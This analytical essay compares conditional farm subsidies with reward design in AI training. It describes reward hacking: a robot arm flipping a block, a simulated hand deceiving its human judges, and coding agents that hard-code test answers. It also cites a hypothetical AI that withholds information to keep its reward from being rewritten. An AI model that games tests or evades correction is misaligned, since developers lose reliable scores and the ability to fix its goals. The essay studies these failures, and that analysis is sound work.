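# How conditions on payments can bring back the incentive they were meant to remove, in farm subsidies and AI training

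## Payments, rewards and proxy measures

A conditional payment is one that the recipient gets in full only if a stated condition holds. Governments use them in farm policy, where a farmer may lose part of a subsidy for polluting a stream or ploughing up protected grass. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they train a system by scoring its behaviour and give low scores to behaviour they do not want. In both fields, a designer sets the payment or reward, and an agent (the farmer, or the AI system in training) responds to it. The target is what the designer wants. It is often hard to observe, so the designer usually bases the condition on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target.

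Some conditions of this kind stop the unwanted behaviour, while others leave it as profitable as before. A condition can also create a reintroduced incentive, which is a reason for the unwanted act that would be weaker or absent if the agent received the same money unconditionally. Farm policy has a long record of reintroduced incentives because governments spent decades paying for output and then tried to stop.

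### Subsidies that reward output

Suppose wheat sells for €120 a tonne and the government adds €30 for every tonne a farmer sells. The farmer will grow any tonne that costs less than €150 to produce, including tonnes that cost more than the €120 market price. With output *q*, price *p*, subsidy *s* per tonne and total cost *c(q)*, the farmer's profit is (*p* + *s*)*q* − *c(q)*, which peaks where one more tonne costs *p* + *s*. The marginal incentive is what an agent gains or loses by doing slightly more of something, and a subsidy per tonne raises it by exactly *s*. If the government instead pays a fixed sum whatever the harvest, the farmer is richer, but profit again peaks where one more tonne costs *p*.

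Under some older American subsidy programmes, producers could collect more money or reduce their revenue risk just by growing more of a supported crop. Burfisher and Hopkins (2003) explained this for the US Department of Agriculture in *Decoupled Payments Increase Households' Well-Being, Not Production*.

European livestock farmers received "headage" payments, a sum for each animal, which gave hill farmers a reason to stock at high densities. *The effect of decoupling on marginal agricultural systems* (Acs, Hanley and colleagues, 2008) reports that overgrazing by the extra animals damaged natural vegetation in some places. It cites a 2005 finding by English Nature, then the government's conservation agency, that two thirds of England's most valuable moorland was in an unfavourable condition, with overgrazing by sheep the most common threat. In 1999 the authorities imposed a 30% cut in stocking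 on six counties in the west of Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Sheep and Pollution*. That article, an opinion piece, describes the same mechanism, though its claim that the premium on a ewe far exceeded the animal's value needs some caution.

### Decoupled payments

A decoupled payment is a farm payment whose amount does not depend on what or how much the farmer now produces. The United States introduced such payments on a large scale with the Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act of 1996. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the act replaced "deficiency payments", which covered the gap between a target price and the market price, with fixed payments. Each farm's payment was based on the past crops and yields of particular fields, and the government announced it in advance for 1996 to 2002. Burfisher and Hopkins put the total at nearly $36 billion, or about $9,000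 a year for the average recipient household. A recipient could leave the land fallow, turn it into pasture or forest, or plant nearly any crop except fruit and vegetables without changing the payment. Congress added emergency aid when crop prices fell, and the fixed payments ended up as about a third of the government support farmers received over the period.

The European Union had been moving in the same direction in steps since 1992, according to a Commission memo reprinted in SeedQuest's *The European Commission's CAP reform proposals*. In June 2003, EU farm ministers agreed to the main change, which was to replace most of the separate crop and livestock premiums with a "single farm payment" based on what each farmer had received in 2000 to 2002. The European Commission's *EU fundamentally reforms its farm policy to accomplish sustainable farming in Europe* (2003) lists the exceptions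 that ministers kept for countries that feared farmers would abandon land. For instance, a government could keep paying up to half of the sheep and goat premiums per animal.

The reformers had several reasons for separating payments from production. The Council of the European Union, in *Council Regulation (EC) No 1782/2003* (2003), wanted farmers free to choose what to grow and called the change a shift "from production support to producer support". In *The new, reformed agricultural policy* (2003), a statement to reporters, Franz Fischler, the commissioner in charge, said farmers would no longer be "urged to overproduce" and presented the reform as a bargaining asset in world trade talks. Trade rules also gave Washington a reason to decouple payments, since at that time they set no limit on decoupled income support.

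Acs and colleagues visited 44 farms in and around the Peak District, an upland national park in England, and built a model of six typical farm types. For each type, the model calculates the mix of animals, land use and labour that yields the highest margin within the farm's limits. Replacing headage payments with the single farm payment in the model mainly lowered stocking, as the arithmetic predicts. The model assumes that farmers maximise their margin at fixed prices, so this result confirms the logic more than it measures what hill farmers went on to do.

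A decoupled payment still has some effect on production because it makes the household richer. A richer household may work less, or may invest in the farm if it previously could not borrow. Burfisher and Hopkins cite a preliminary estimate that recipients worked 1 to 1.5 fewer hours on the farm for every $1,000 received. These effects come from higher income and wealth rather than from a reward for producing an extra tonne.

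### Standards attached to the payment

Decoupling also gave governments a way to enforce standards on individual farmers. Officials can cut a direct payment to a farmer who drains a wetland, but they cannot withhold a guaranteed high price from that farmer alone, because it reaches every seller through the market. For this reason, Legg and Diakosavvas (2010), in the OECD report *Environmental Cross Compliance in Agriculture*, treat a system of direct payments or input subsidies as a precondition for cross compliance, which the EU now calls conditionality. Under such a scheme, farmers who breach environmental, health or animal welfare standards lose some of their payment.

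The 2003 reform introduced both decoupling and conditionality. The Council told member states to withdraw aid "in whole or in part", in proportion to the breach, from farmers who did not meet basic standards. American recipients of the 1996 payments also had to comply with conservation and wetland provisions.

The European standards come from two sources. "Statutory management requirements" are laws that bind all farmers, whether or not they take subsidies (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Conditionality adds a loss of subsidy to any penalty the law already carries. The standards of "good agricultural and environmental condition" cover matters such as soil erosion and the upkeep of landscape features. Under the 2013 rules, inspectors generally checked one percent of recipients on the farm, and the usual cut for a breach was three percent of the payment, with larger cuts for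 serious, repeated or intentional breaches, according to *Cross-compliance* by Germany's federal agriculture ministry (BMEL). *PE-CONS 49/25* (2025), an amendment to the current rules by the European Parliament and Council, exempts small farmers from conditionality on the ground that checking them brings too little benefit for the expense.

Decoupling stops a farmer's payment from varying with tonnes or ewes. Conditionality makes it vary again, this time with whatever the condition measures, which gives the farmer a marginal incentive to change that quantity. That is usually the purpose, but whether it helps depends on how the measured quantity relates to the harm.

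### Reward in the training of AI systems

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by making behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely. The system has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In each round of training, the policy produces one or more actions, such as a move in a game or a written answer, and a grader scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal settings so that actions that scored better than usual become more probable and those that scored worse become less probable. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever raises its expected reward, the average score it would earn over many attempts.

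Training adjusts a model using only the grader's score, so the designer's intention affects the adjustment only through the grader. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Researchers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Earning a high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal is called reward hacking. The learning algorithm had worked properly, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss.

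The Lego task used a reward formula written by hand. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a good summary or a polite refusal, so developers often train a second program, the reward model, to score outputs. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to assign scores that reproduce those choices, commonly by the rule that a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are their scores. If the scores are equal, each output has an even chance of being preferred, and as the gap widens, the preference for the higher-scoring output becomes nearly certain. Once trained, the reward model can grade far more outputs than people could read.

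Training a reward model on human judgments is attractive because it is often easier to judge a result than to specify one. But the model learns from what the human judges could see. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the people watching think it had succeeded.

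### Why designers fall back on proxies

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that most of the interesting failures of this kind have deeper causes than careless drafting, and that economists had already catalogued these causes for contracts. People who draft a contract cannot think of every circumstance, and working out terms for the ones they do think of takes effort. Some facts are also hidden from the other party, or can be observed but not proved to a court at reasonable cost. A reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers in training, has matching limits, except that the last obstacle is usually a learning problem that no known technique can solve. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

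The EU wants to keep the carbon that long-undisturbed grassland holds in its soil. Measuring soil carbon in every field every year would be slow and expensive, so EU farm law uses the number of years a field has been in grass as a proxy. A field counts as permanent grassland once it has been in grass and outside the farm's crop rotation for at least five years, and the 2025 amendment lets member states extend the period to seven. A field's age is easy to check against old subsidy claims, and older grassland usually has undisturbed soil. But the rules run into trouble because a farmer can change a field's recorded age by ploughing it.

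Developers who train AI systems to write software want code that gives the right result on every input. They cannot try every input, so they run the code on a list of test cases and reward the system when the code passes. If the task is to sort numbers and the list has twenty cases, a correct program passes, but so does a program that stores the twenty expected answers and returns nonsense for anything else.

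A designer can sometimes choose a proxy that is closer to the target. Legg and Diakosavvas distinguish conditions that set an outcome, such as a maximum soil loss, from conditions that require a practice, such as a method of tillage. The outcome is closer to what the government cares about, but it is harder to measure and depends partly on the weather, so a government has good reason to settle for the practice.

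The tendency of proxies to become less reliable with use is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. Central bankers had found that the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy became unreliable when they tried to steer by it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" here means the proxy people aim at, not what the payer ultimately wants.) The law describes a tendency, and some proxies remain reliable under pressure. How much pressure a proxy can take depends on its mathematical relation to what the payer ultimately wants.

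### How far the comparison between farmer and AI system goes

A farmer paid per head of livestock and a robot arm rewarded for height both increase the quantity being measured, and neither gains anything from the parts of the designer's goal that the measure leaves out. This similarity is enough to apply results about incentives from one field to the other.

Farmers and AI systems get their aims differently. Before any payment arrives, a farmer already wants an income, and perhaps likes keeping sheep or wishes to pass on the land. The subsidy leaves those aims unchanged, so if it ends, the farmer reconsiders with the same aims as before. Human agents "come with their own utility functions", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put it, while the designer sets the goal of an AI system. The reward partly shapes the system's dispositions, so a policy that learned in training to store test answers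 may go on doing so after the rewards stop.

A fixed payment also affects farmers and AI systems differently. In the model of Acs and colleagues, removing the decoupled payment pushed net farm incomes below zero and led farmers to abandon some land, even though the payment rewarded no particular act. Adding the same constant to an AI system's reward on every attempt does not change the best policy, because it raises all the scores equally and keeps them in the same order. Farmers can also read a new rule and act on it before the first payment, or decline the scheme, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changes a policy only through scores on things the policy has tried.

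Law and custom can fill gaps in a contract, but a training algorithm applies a reward function as written. If a seller delivers rotten peas under a contract that mentions only their weight, law and custom still require the peas to be of acceptable quality. Similarly, the Council's 2003 regulation denies support to farmers who have "artificially created the conditions" for getting it, so officials can look past the letter of the rule to what the farmer was doing.

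Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield qualify their contrast by noting that designer and system share a goal only in principle, because the stated reward may differ from what people value. Once training has begun on such a reward, a conflict of interest becomes possible. They consider a system, more advanced than those of 2018, that predicts its designer will rewrite the reward and withholds information to keep the old one. Such a system would be more like the farmer, since it would already have aims when the new reward was introduced.

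## What it means for a condition to bring an incentive back

Farmers and AI systems in training both respond to the total return on an act, which is what the act earns by itself plus any change it makes to the payment or reward. A formula for this total shows when a condition removes an incentive, leaves one in place or adds one.

### A model of a conditional payment

Let *y* be the amount of the unwanted act, such as kilograms of fertiliser beyond what the government wants. *B(y)* is what the agent gains from the act after ordinary costs, leaving the payment aside. The payment is *T(m)*, where *m* is the measure. The measure depends on *y*, and it may also depend on manipulation, *z*, which is anything the agent does to change the measure without changing the act. Manipulation costs *c(z)*. The agent's total return is

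*B(y)* + *T(m)* − *c(z)*

and the return to doing slightly more of the act is

*B′(y)* + *T′(m)* · ∂*m*/∂*y*.

Here *B′(y)* is the marginal gain from the act itself, *T′(m)* is the extra payment for each point on the measure, and ∂*m*/∂*y* is how many points the measure changes with one more unit of the act. The condition removes the incentive only if the sum is zero or negative. Suppose one more kilogram of fertiliser adds €3 of profit and takes two points off a water-quality score. If the government pays €1 a point, the farmer still gains €1 by spreading the extra kilogram, but at €2 a point the farmer loses €1.

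Many conditions are pass-or-fail. The payment stays the same until the agent crosses a limit and then disappears, so the marginal return says little and the agent has to compare totals. Suppose the payment is *P*. The agent gets it with probability *p*₀ after avoiding the act and *p*₁ after committing it, and hiding the act costs *c*. The act pays if

*B* + *p*₁*P* − *c* > *p*₀*P*.

In words, the act pays if it earns more than the payment the agent can expect to lose plus the cost of hiding it.

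### Four ways a condition can fail

A condition may be too weak to remove the incentive completely. The act lowers the measure and so reduces the payment, but by less than the act earns. The incentive is smaller, and the designer can remove the rest by paying more per point of the measure or checking more often.

Sometimes the measure does not register the act at all. Then ∂*m*/∂*y* is zero, the payment is the same whether or not the agent acts, and the agent's incentive is still *B′(y)*. Raising the payment costs money but does not change that incentive.

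An agent may also lose less by manipulating the measure than by complying. It can give up the act and lose *B*, commit it openly and lose some of the payment, or commit it and spend *c* on repairing the measure. If *c* is the smallest of these losses, the agent manipulates. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a similar choice for people facing a pass mark. They can improve, which takes more effort but is reliable, or manipulate, which takes less effort but may not work. People close to the mark prefer to manipulate, and if improvement takes enough effort, everyone who tries to pass does so by manipulation. Moving the pass mark changes where people switch, but the overall pattern depends only on the relative effort and effectiveness of improvement and manipulation.

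The worst case is when an act improves the measure. ∂*m*/∂*y* is then positive, so the payment adds to the gain from the act instead of reducing it. A larger payment would fix a weak condition but makes this problem worse, so a designer needs to know which problem exists before increasing the payment.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a farmer can earn an extra €60 by spreading more fertiliser than the government wants, and the government pays €100 to farmers who stay under a limit.

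If inspectors check every farm and find every breach, the extra fertiliser earns €60 and loses €100, so the farmer does better without it. If a farmer over the limit has only a 10% chance of losing the payment, the expected loss is €10 and the extra fertiliser is still worth €50. Now suppose that inspectors rely on a record of purchases, and that a neighbour will buy the fertiliser on the farmer's behalf for €5. The farmer keeps the €100 and gains €55. (If the neighbour did it for nothing, the record would not register the act and the gain would be the full €60.)

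Suppose instead that the government will enforce the limit only from next year, and will base each farm's limit on its recorded use this year. Every farmer gets this year's €100 however much fertiliser they spread. Spreading more this year secures a higher limit for later, which the farmer values at €20. This brings the total value of the extra fertiliser to €80.

| Rule | Value of the act if it earns €60 by itself | Value of the act if it loses €10 by itself |
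|---|---|---|
| €100 with no condition | +60 | −10 |
| Limit with full checks | 60 − 100 = −40 | −10 − 100 = −110 |
| Limit with a 10% chance of losing the payment | 60 − 10 = +50 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Limit, with unrecorded purchases through a neighbour | 60 − 5 = +55 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| Future limit based on this year's use | 60 + 20 = +80 | −10 + 20 = +10 |

### The comparison with an unconditional payment

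A condition brings an incentive back if an act pays better under the conditional payment than under an unconditional payment of the same size. A farmer gets an unconditional €100 whether or not they spread extra fertiliser, so spreading it is worth only what it earns by itself. The payments must be the same size so that any effect of the farmer being richer is the same in both cases.

In the example, only the future limit meets this definition, because it raises the value of the act from €60 to €80. The weak checks and the unrecorded purchases leave most of the original incentive in place, so these conditions fail and the government may be wasting its money. But they give the farmer no more reason to over-fertilise than before.

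The difference is easier to see in the right-hand column, where the extra fertiliser costs €10 more than it adds in crops. The farmer would not spread it with no payment, with an unconditional payment, or under the limit with full checks, weak checks or a friendly neighbour. Under the future limit, spreading it earns the farmer €10, so the farmer spreads it despite the loss on crops. Payments based on a farm's past crops, like the American ones of 1996, can create the same kind of incentive if farmers expect the government to update the record.

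The same column shows a different kind of waste. If the government pays this farmer €100 for staying under the limit, it pays for something the farmer would have done anyway. Economists call such a payment non-additional. It doesn't change the farmer's behaviour, but it gives nobody a reason to use more fertiliser.

Moral hazard is closer to a reintroduced incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the term for cases in which an agent has private information about the action it has chosen. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the standard example of insurance in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). An insured driver may take less care, and the insurer sees only whether the driver makes a claim. The two ideas overlap, because a payout after an accident favours carelessness more than a fixed sum would. But the insurer ties the payout to accidents to cover them,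 whereas a reintroduced incentive comes from a condition meant to discourage the act. A reintroduced incentive also does not need a hidden action. Under the future limit, the farmer gains because the government sees every kilogram the farmer buys this year.

The definition applies to one act at a time. If the €100 came without conditions, no farmer would pay a neighbour €5 to buy fertiliser for them. A limit based on purchase records therefore makes over-fertilising slightly less profitable but also creates a reason to conceal purchases. If the concealment does harm, for instance by making records that the government needs for other purposes inaccurate, the designer has to count that harm too.

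### A coding model graded by tests

The same model applies to an AI system that learns to write software, but the meaning of *B(y)* is less obvious there because the system, unlike a farmer, gets its aims from its designer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes AI misalignment entirely to the designer's failure to convey the right reward. On this view, the gain from an unwanted act must come from some other part of the reward.

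Suppose a developer wants a model to write programs that work on every input but, to save computing time, deducts a little reward for each step the model takes. The unwanted act is leaving the hard inputs unhandled, and *B(y)* is the deductions the model avoids by doing so. The developer then adds a reward for passing tests. If that reward is smaller than the deductions avoided, the condition is too weak and the model learns to skip the hard inputs. If none of the tests includes a hard input, they can't detect the unwanted act. If storing the expected answers takes fewer steps than solving the problem, the model loses less reward by manipulating the tests than by complying.

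The act can also raise the measured result. Suppose the grader scores the share of completed tests that passed and leaves out any test that times out. A program that hangs on the hard inputs then scores higher than one that attempts them and gets some wrong. With a flat reward, the only gain from skipping the hard inputs would be avoiding the deductions for extra steps. This grader also gives a higher score for skipping them, which brings the incentive back.

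Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests miss. They gave AI coding agents, which write, run and revise code with little human help, 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests and run it repeatedly while they worked. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests tried each type of query command separately, and the hidden tests used several commands in one query. The written specification required the combinations too, so a correct program would pass both sets.

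Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, and even the strongest did somewhat worse. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. In a plain case of manipulation, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored test inputs.

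Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary error, since an agent can build each feature correctly and still fail to make them work together. Either way, the visible tests missed the fault. The experiment cannot show that the tests reintroduced an incentive, because it had no comparison group working without them. The agents also used the test results to revise their code, not to update their policies, so the findings are weaker evidence of what a model would learn in training.

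### Kerr on rewarding A while hoping for B

Management researchers described payments that encourage the wrong behaviour long before AI developers encountered the problem. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Yet many organisations reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Kerr blames this partly on managers' fondness for simple numerical standards and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He adds that in some cases the organisation privately wants the behaviour it condemns.

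His examples include more than one kind of failure. A large American insurance company gave raises of 5% to outstanding workers, 4% to most others and 3% to workers guilty of gross negligence. The extra percentage point for outstanding work was too little to make many people work harder. The company also judged the accuracy of its claims department by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much, so overpaying improved the measure, and new employees soon learned the unofficial rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

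The company's attendance rule clearly brought back an incentive to stay off work. Anyone absent or late three times within six months lost their entire next raise. But the company counted occasions, not days, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. A worker who was off sick for the second time and worried about a third could stay at home until the first absence was more than six months old, so that it no longer counted. Workers would not have had this reason to stay away longer if the raise had not depended on attendance. Those with 20 years' service had even less reason to hurry back, since their tax-free sickness benefit was 90% of normal salary.

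Kerr found another example in American rewards for whistleblowers, who could collect up to 30% of the amount of a fraud. If a fraud grows from $1 million to $2 million while an employee waits to report it, the maximum reward rises from $300,000 to $600,000. A fixed reward would remove this reason to wait.

He also describes competency hearings in Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a ruling of incapacity. The fees favoured that ruling, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much the fees affected the outcomes, because petitioners may have brought mainly clear cases. Finding out would require comparing these results with rulings made under a flat fee.

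Bigger rewards can also make a poor measure more harmful. Kerr's *Organizational Rewards* describes one of the world's largest insurers, whose poor performance measures did little harm while the rewards were tiny. After the company made the rewards more attractive without fixing the measures, employees began to compete in harmful ways and manipulate the numbers. This is an anecdote about an unnamed company, but it fits the model, in which *T′(m)* multiplies an act's effect on the measure. A bigger reward therefore also makes harmful ways of raising the measure more profitable.

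*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends such reward systems, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can help them do so. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises how others used Kerr's argument. It says that much of the later research on accounting and control treated measurement and reward as enough to produce the desired behaviour, and neglected companies' other means of producing it. Kerr himself accepted that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work without any formal reward. In the model, such motives belong in *B(y)*, because people who dislike cheating gain less from it.

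### Whether an imperfect measure can be enough

The model does not support the claim that every condition based on an imperfect measure will fail, despite the many examples of failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite a version of Goodhart's law that is nearly that general.

A large enough payment can make a farmer comply with the fertiliser limit even if careless inspectors often get it wrong. Suppose a farmer who complies gets the payment 90% of the time, because inspectors wrongly fail some honest farmers, and a farmer who does not comply gets it 30% of the time, because they miss some breaches. Complying then raises the chance of payment by 60 percentage points. With a payment of €100, that is worth €60, which equals the gain from the extra fertiliser. With a payment of €120, it is worth €72, so the farmer complies.

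Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, use the same calculation to show that the rule that gets the most people to comply is almost never the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. To get the most compliance, the designer should set the pass mark where the difference between the chances of passing with and without complying is greatest. Unlike this mark, the most accurate mark depends on how many people comply. If most people comply, a more lenient mark is more accurate because it wrongly fails fewer of them, but it also weakens the incentive to comply. The two marks can be the same only if exactly half of the people comply. The result assumes that the designer announces the rule in advance and keeps to it.

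A designer can also combine measures that would each fail alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a teacher who wants a student to study but sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each score, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds three points to the homework. If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating is the best use of the student's time. If the two scores count equally, studying is the best use, because it adds four points an hour in total while cheating or copying adds three.

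Whether grading can get the student to study depends on how long it takes to earn the same scores without studying. Matching one hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each earned five points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, which would leave the student 12 minutes to spare, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then get the student to study.

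Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds in general. If an agent can replace the wanted effort with a mix of other acts that takes less effort and scores at least as well on every measure, no rule that rewards higher scores will get the agent to make the wanted effort. If no such mix exists, rewarding a weighted sum of the measures is enough. The proof assumes that the agent always finds its best response and that the designer knows how much each act changes each measure, though designers often have to guess this.

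The government in the fertiliser example could use the same approach by testing the water that drains from the fields as well as checking purchases. Fertiliser bought through a neighbour would be missing from the farmer's purchase record but would still show up in the water, so hiding it would cost the farmer more than €5. Better records alone would not solve the problem of the future limit, because the farmer would still gain €20 by using more this year, even if the records were correct to the kilogram.

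## Decoupled farm payments whose eligibility rules tie them back to production

A government needs rules about who qualifies for a payment and for how much, even when the amount does not depend on this year's harvest. Farm payments usually depend on which fields count, what grew there in the past and what the farmer may do with them now. If farmers can change any of these by farming differently, they have a reason to do so.

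### Base acres

American payments depend on base acres, the acreage of each crop that the government uses to calculate a farm's payments. Base acres reflect what the farm grew in the past, so a farm with 100 base acres of corn collects corn payments even if it now grows soybeans on all of them. Under the 2002 farm act, the fixed "direct payment" for corn was 28 cents a bushel on 85% of the base acres, or about $37 a year per base acre at a recorded yield of 157 bushels an acre.

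*Are U.S. Agricultural Subsidies Amber or Green?* (Khandelwal 2005) describes how the 1996 act changed the way a farm's base was set. Before the act, the base was the average area the farm had planted over the previous five years, so planting more of a crop raised later payments. The act froze the base at the average for 1991 to 1995. The plan became public in June 1995, when most of that year's planting was over, so farmers had little chance to raise their base by planting more.

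The 2002 act gave farmers a one-time option to replace the frozen record with their average plantings in 1998 to 2001. Anyone who had planted extra cotton in those years could collect cotton payments on it in every year of the new act. An acre of cotton or rice base was worth considerably more than an acre of barley or oats base, and Khandelwal cites evidence that farmers used the update to swap lower-value base for higher-value base.

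### What an expected update is worth

Suppose a base acre of wheat pays $40 a year, and a farmer thinks there is an even chance that the next farm act will recalculate the base as the average of four years' plantings, including this year's. If it does, one more acre of wheat this year would add a quarter of a base acre, worth $10 a year, or $60 if the act lasts six years. The expected gain in payments from planting that acre is therefore $30, ignoring interest.

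If hay would earn the farmer $20 an acre more than wheat this year, the farmer still does better by planting wheat, because the expected $30 outweighs the $20. The same money paid on a permanently fixed base would leave hay more profitable, so the possibility of an update has brought back an incentive to grow wheat. The incentive depends on how likely the farmer thinks an update is, and at these prices the farmer switches to wheat once that chance passes one in three.

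Hendricks and Sumner, in *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply* (2014), work this out for corn and soybeans in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana. Their farmer looks ahead to two farm acts of six years each, and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. An acre planted now counts under the first act if that act updates the base. It counts under the second only if the first act updates the base and the second leaves it alone, since another update would use later plantings. If each act has a probability *δ* of updating the base and the programme is certain to continue, the expected value of planting one more acre is

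*δV*₁ + *δ*(1 − *δ*)*V*₂,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the present values of the extra payments under the two acts. The table works through their figures for an even chance of updating and low future crop prices, which trigger additional payments on base acres.

| | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment per base acre per year | $69 | $24 |
| Yearly gain from one more acre planted now, if the base is updated | $17 | $6 |
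| Expected value of that gain over both acts | $59 | $21 |
| Market revenue per acre | $674 | $424 |
| Expected value as a share of market revenue | 8.8% | 4.9% |

In this region, farmers mostly plant more corn by planting fewer soybeans, so they gain future corn payments but lose future soybean payments. Hendricks and Sumner therefore subtract three quarters of the soybean percentage from the corn percentage, which leaves about 5.1%. They assume that a 10% rise in the return to corn increases corn area by 3%, so the expected update adds about 1.5% to the corn area. With high future prices, the increase is 0.7%. Ignoring the soybean payments would overstate the effect by 72% at low prices and by 114% at high prices.

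If both acts are sure to update the base, the value of an extra acre of corn rises from $59 to about $87. The incentive does not double, because this year's planting will count only until the second update, which removes the second term of the formula.

Hendricks and Sumner think their estimates are more likely too high than too low, partly because they assume updating is compulsory, whereas in 2002 farmers could decline it. But they lower their estimate for the low-price case by calculating future payments with corn at $2 a bushel and current revenue with corn at $4.01. If corn and soybeans were already at the low prices when the farmer planted, the same expected payments would be a larger share of revenue, and the estimated increase in corn would roughly double, to a little over 3%.

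### Whether farmers planted for an update

In 2005, farmers in Iowa and Mississippi surveyed by Coble, Miller and Hudson (cited in Hendricks and Sumner) put the chance of being allowed to update their base in the next farm act at 40% on average. Only about 4% of the Iowa farmers, and 10.2% of soybean growers and 15.7% of cotton growers in Mississippi, reported changing their plantings in anticipation. Surveys can identify beliefs and intentions, but they do not measure how many acres changed, and some farmers may be reluctant to admit that they plant for the subsidy.

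Khandelwal found in farm data from the US Department of Agriculture that plantings before 2002 followed the payments that an update would bring, most clearly in 2001, the last year that counted towards an update. He then fitted a model of a profit-maximising farmer to the data and estimated that farmers in 2001 put the chance of an update at 42%. In the model, this expectation changed the area of cotton and rice by only 1.4% to 2.3%, compared with 3.5% to 5.8% if farmers had been certain. This method comes closer than a survey to measuring what farmers did, but the percentages depend on whether the model correctly describes how farmers choose crops. Khandelwal also notes that 40% of farmers later updated their base, which is close to his 42%. This is weak support for his estimate, because the share of farmers who take up an option can differ greatly from how likely they had thought it was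 to be offered.

McIntosh, Shogren and Dohlman studied the question in an experiment. Participants divided tokens, which stood for acres, between a crop that earned payments on a historical base and one that did not. *How coupled are decoupled farm payments?* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2007) reviews a 2006 draft of the study, which reported that payments triggered by low prices moved 5.43% of the base towards the subsidised crop. When the rules might also change, the shift was 7.92%. But Hendricks and Sumner report that the published version found no statistically significant effect of possible base updates. The uncertain rules included a chance that the programme would end, which reduces the value of building up a base, so the experiment could not isolate the incentive to plant for an update.

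Simulations can isolate the effect of expecting an update, because the researcher can change the chance of an update and hold everything else fixed. In Bhaskar and Beghin's model, an Iowa farmer plants at most 6% more corn in anticipation of an update, and about 3% more on average across the cases they tried. The farmer grows only corn, so the model leaves out the soybean payments that a farmer would give up by planting more corn. Simulations also assume that farmers notice and act on a few dollars of uncertain future payments.

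The studies all find that the incentive is real, but most find that the response is small. In work he used for Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies, Sumner assumed a 60% chance of an update within five years. He calculated that this possibility tied payments to current planting 27% as strongly as if they were paid on actual output. The 27% measures how strongly each dollar of payment depends on planting. The change in area could still be 1% or 2%, because it also depends on how large the payments are relative to crop revenue and how readily farmers switch crops.

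### The fruit and vegetable rule

The American government reduced or stopped the payments if farmers planted most kinds of fruits or vegetables on their base acres. Brazil challenged the payments at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body ruled on the case, *US – Upland Cotton*, in 2005.

WTO rules exempt some subsidies from spending limits, on the ground that they distort trade little or not at all. For a payment to qualify as decoupled income support, its amount "shall not be related to, or based on, the type or volume of production" in any year after a fixed base period. The United States argued that a ban on certain crops does not relate the payment to production, because it only specifies what farmers may not grow. It added that a farmer could grow nothing and still be paid.

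The judges disagreed. If a farmer loses the payment by growing vegetables but not by growing cotton, the payment depends on the type of crop, and the farmer has an incentive to switch to one that keeps it. Suppose the payment is $35 an acre, and vegetables would earn $20 an acre more than cotton. A farmer who gets the payment either way would grow vegetables, but one who would lose it by growing them makes $15 an acre more with cotton. The law does not require cotton, but the condition makes every permitted crop more attractive relative to vegetables.

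Farmers who grow nothing also keep the payment, but the lower panel found that the overwhelming majority continued to grow permitted crops, and that the restriction ruled out a significant part of their choices. The Appellate Body said that a ban on all production might still qualify as decoupled, because it would not steer land from one crop to another. A ban on only some crops reduces the area planted with those crops and increases the area planted with others.

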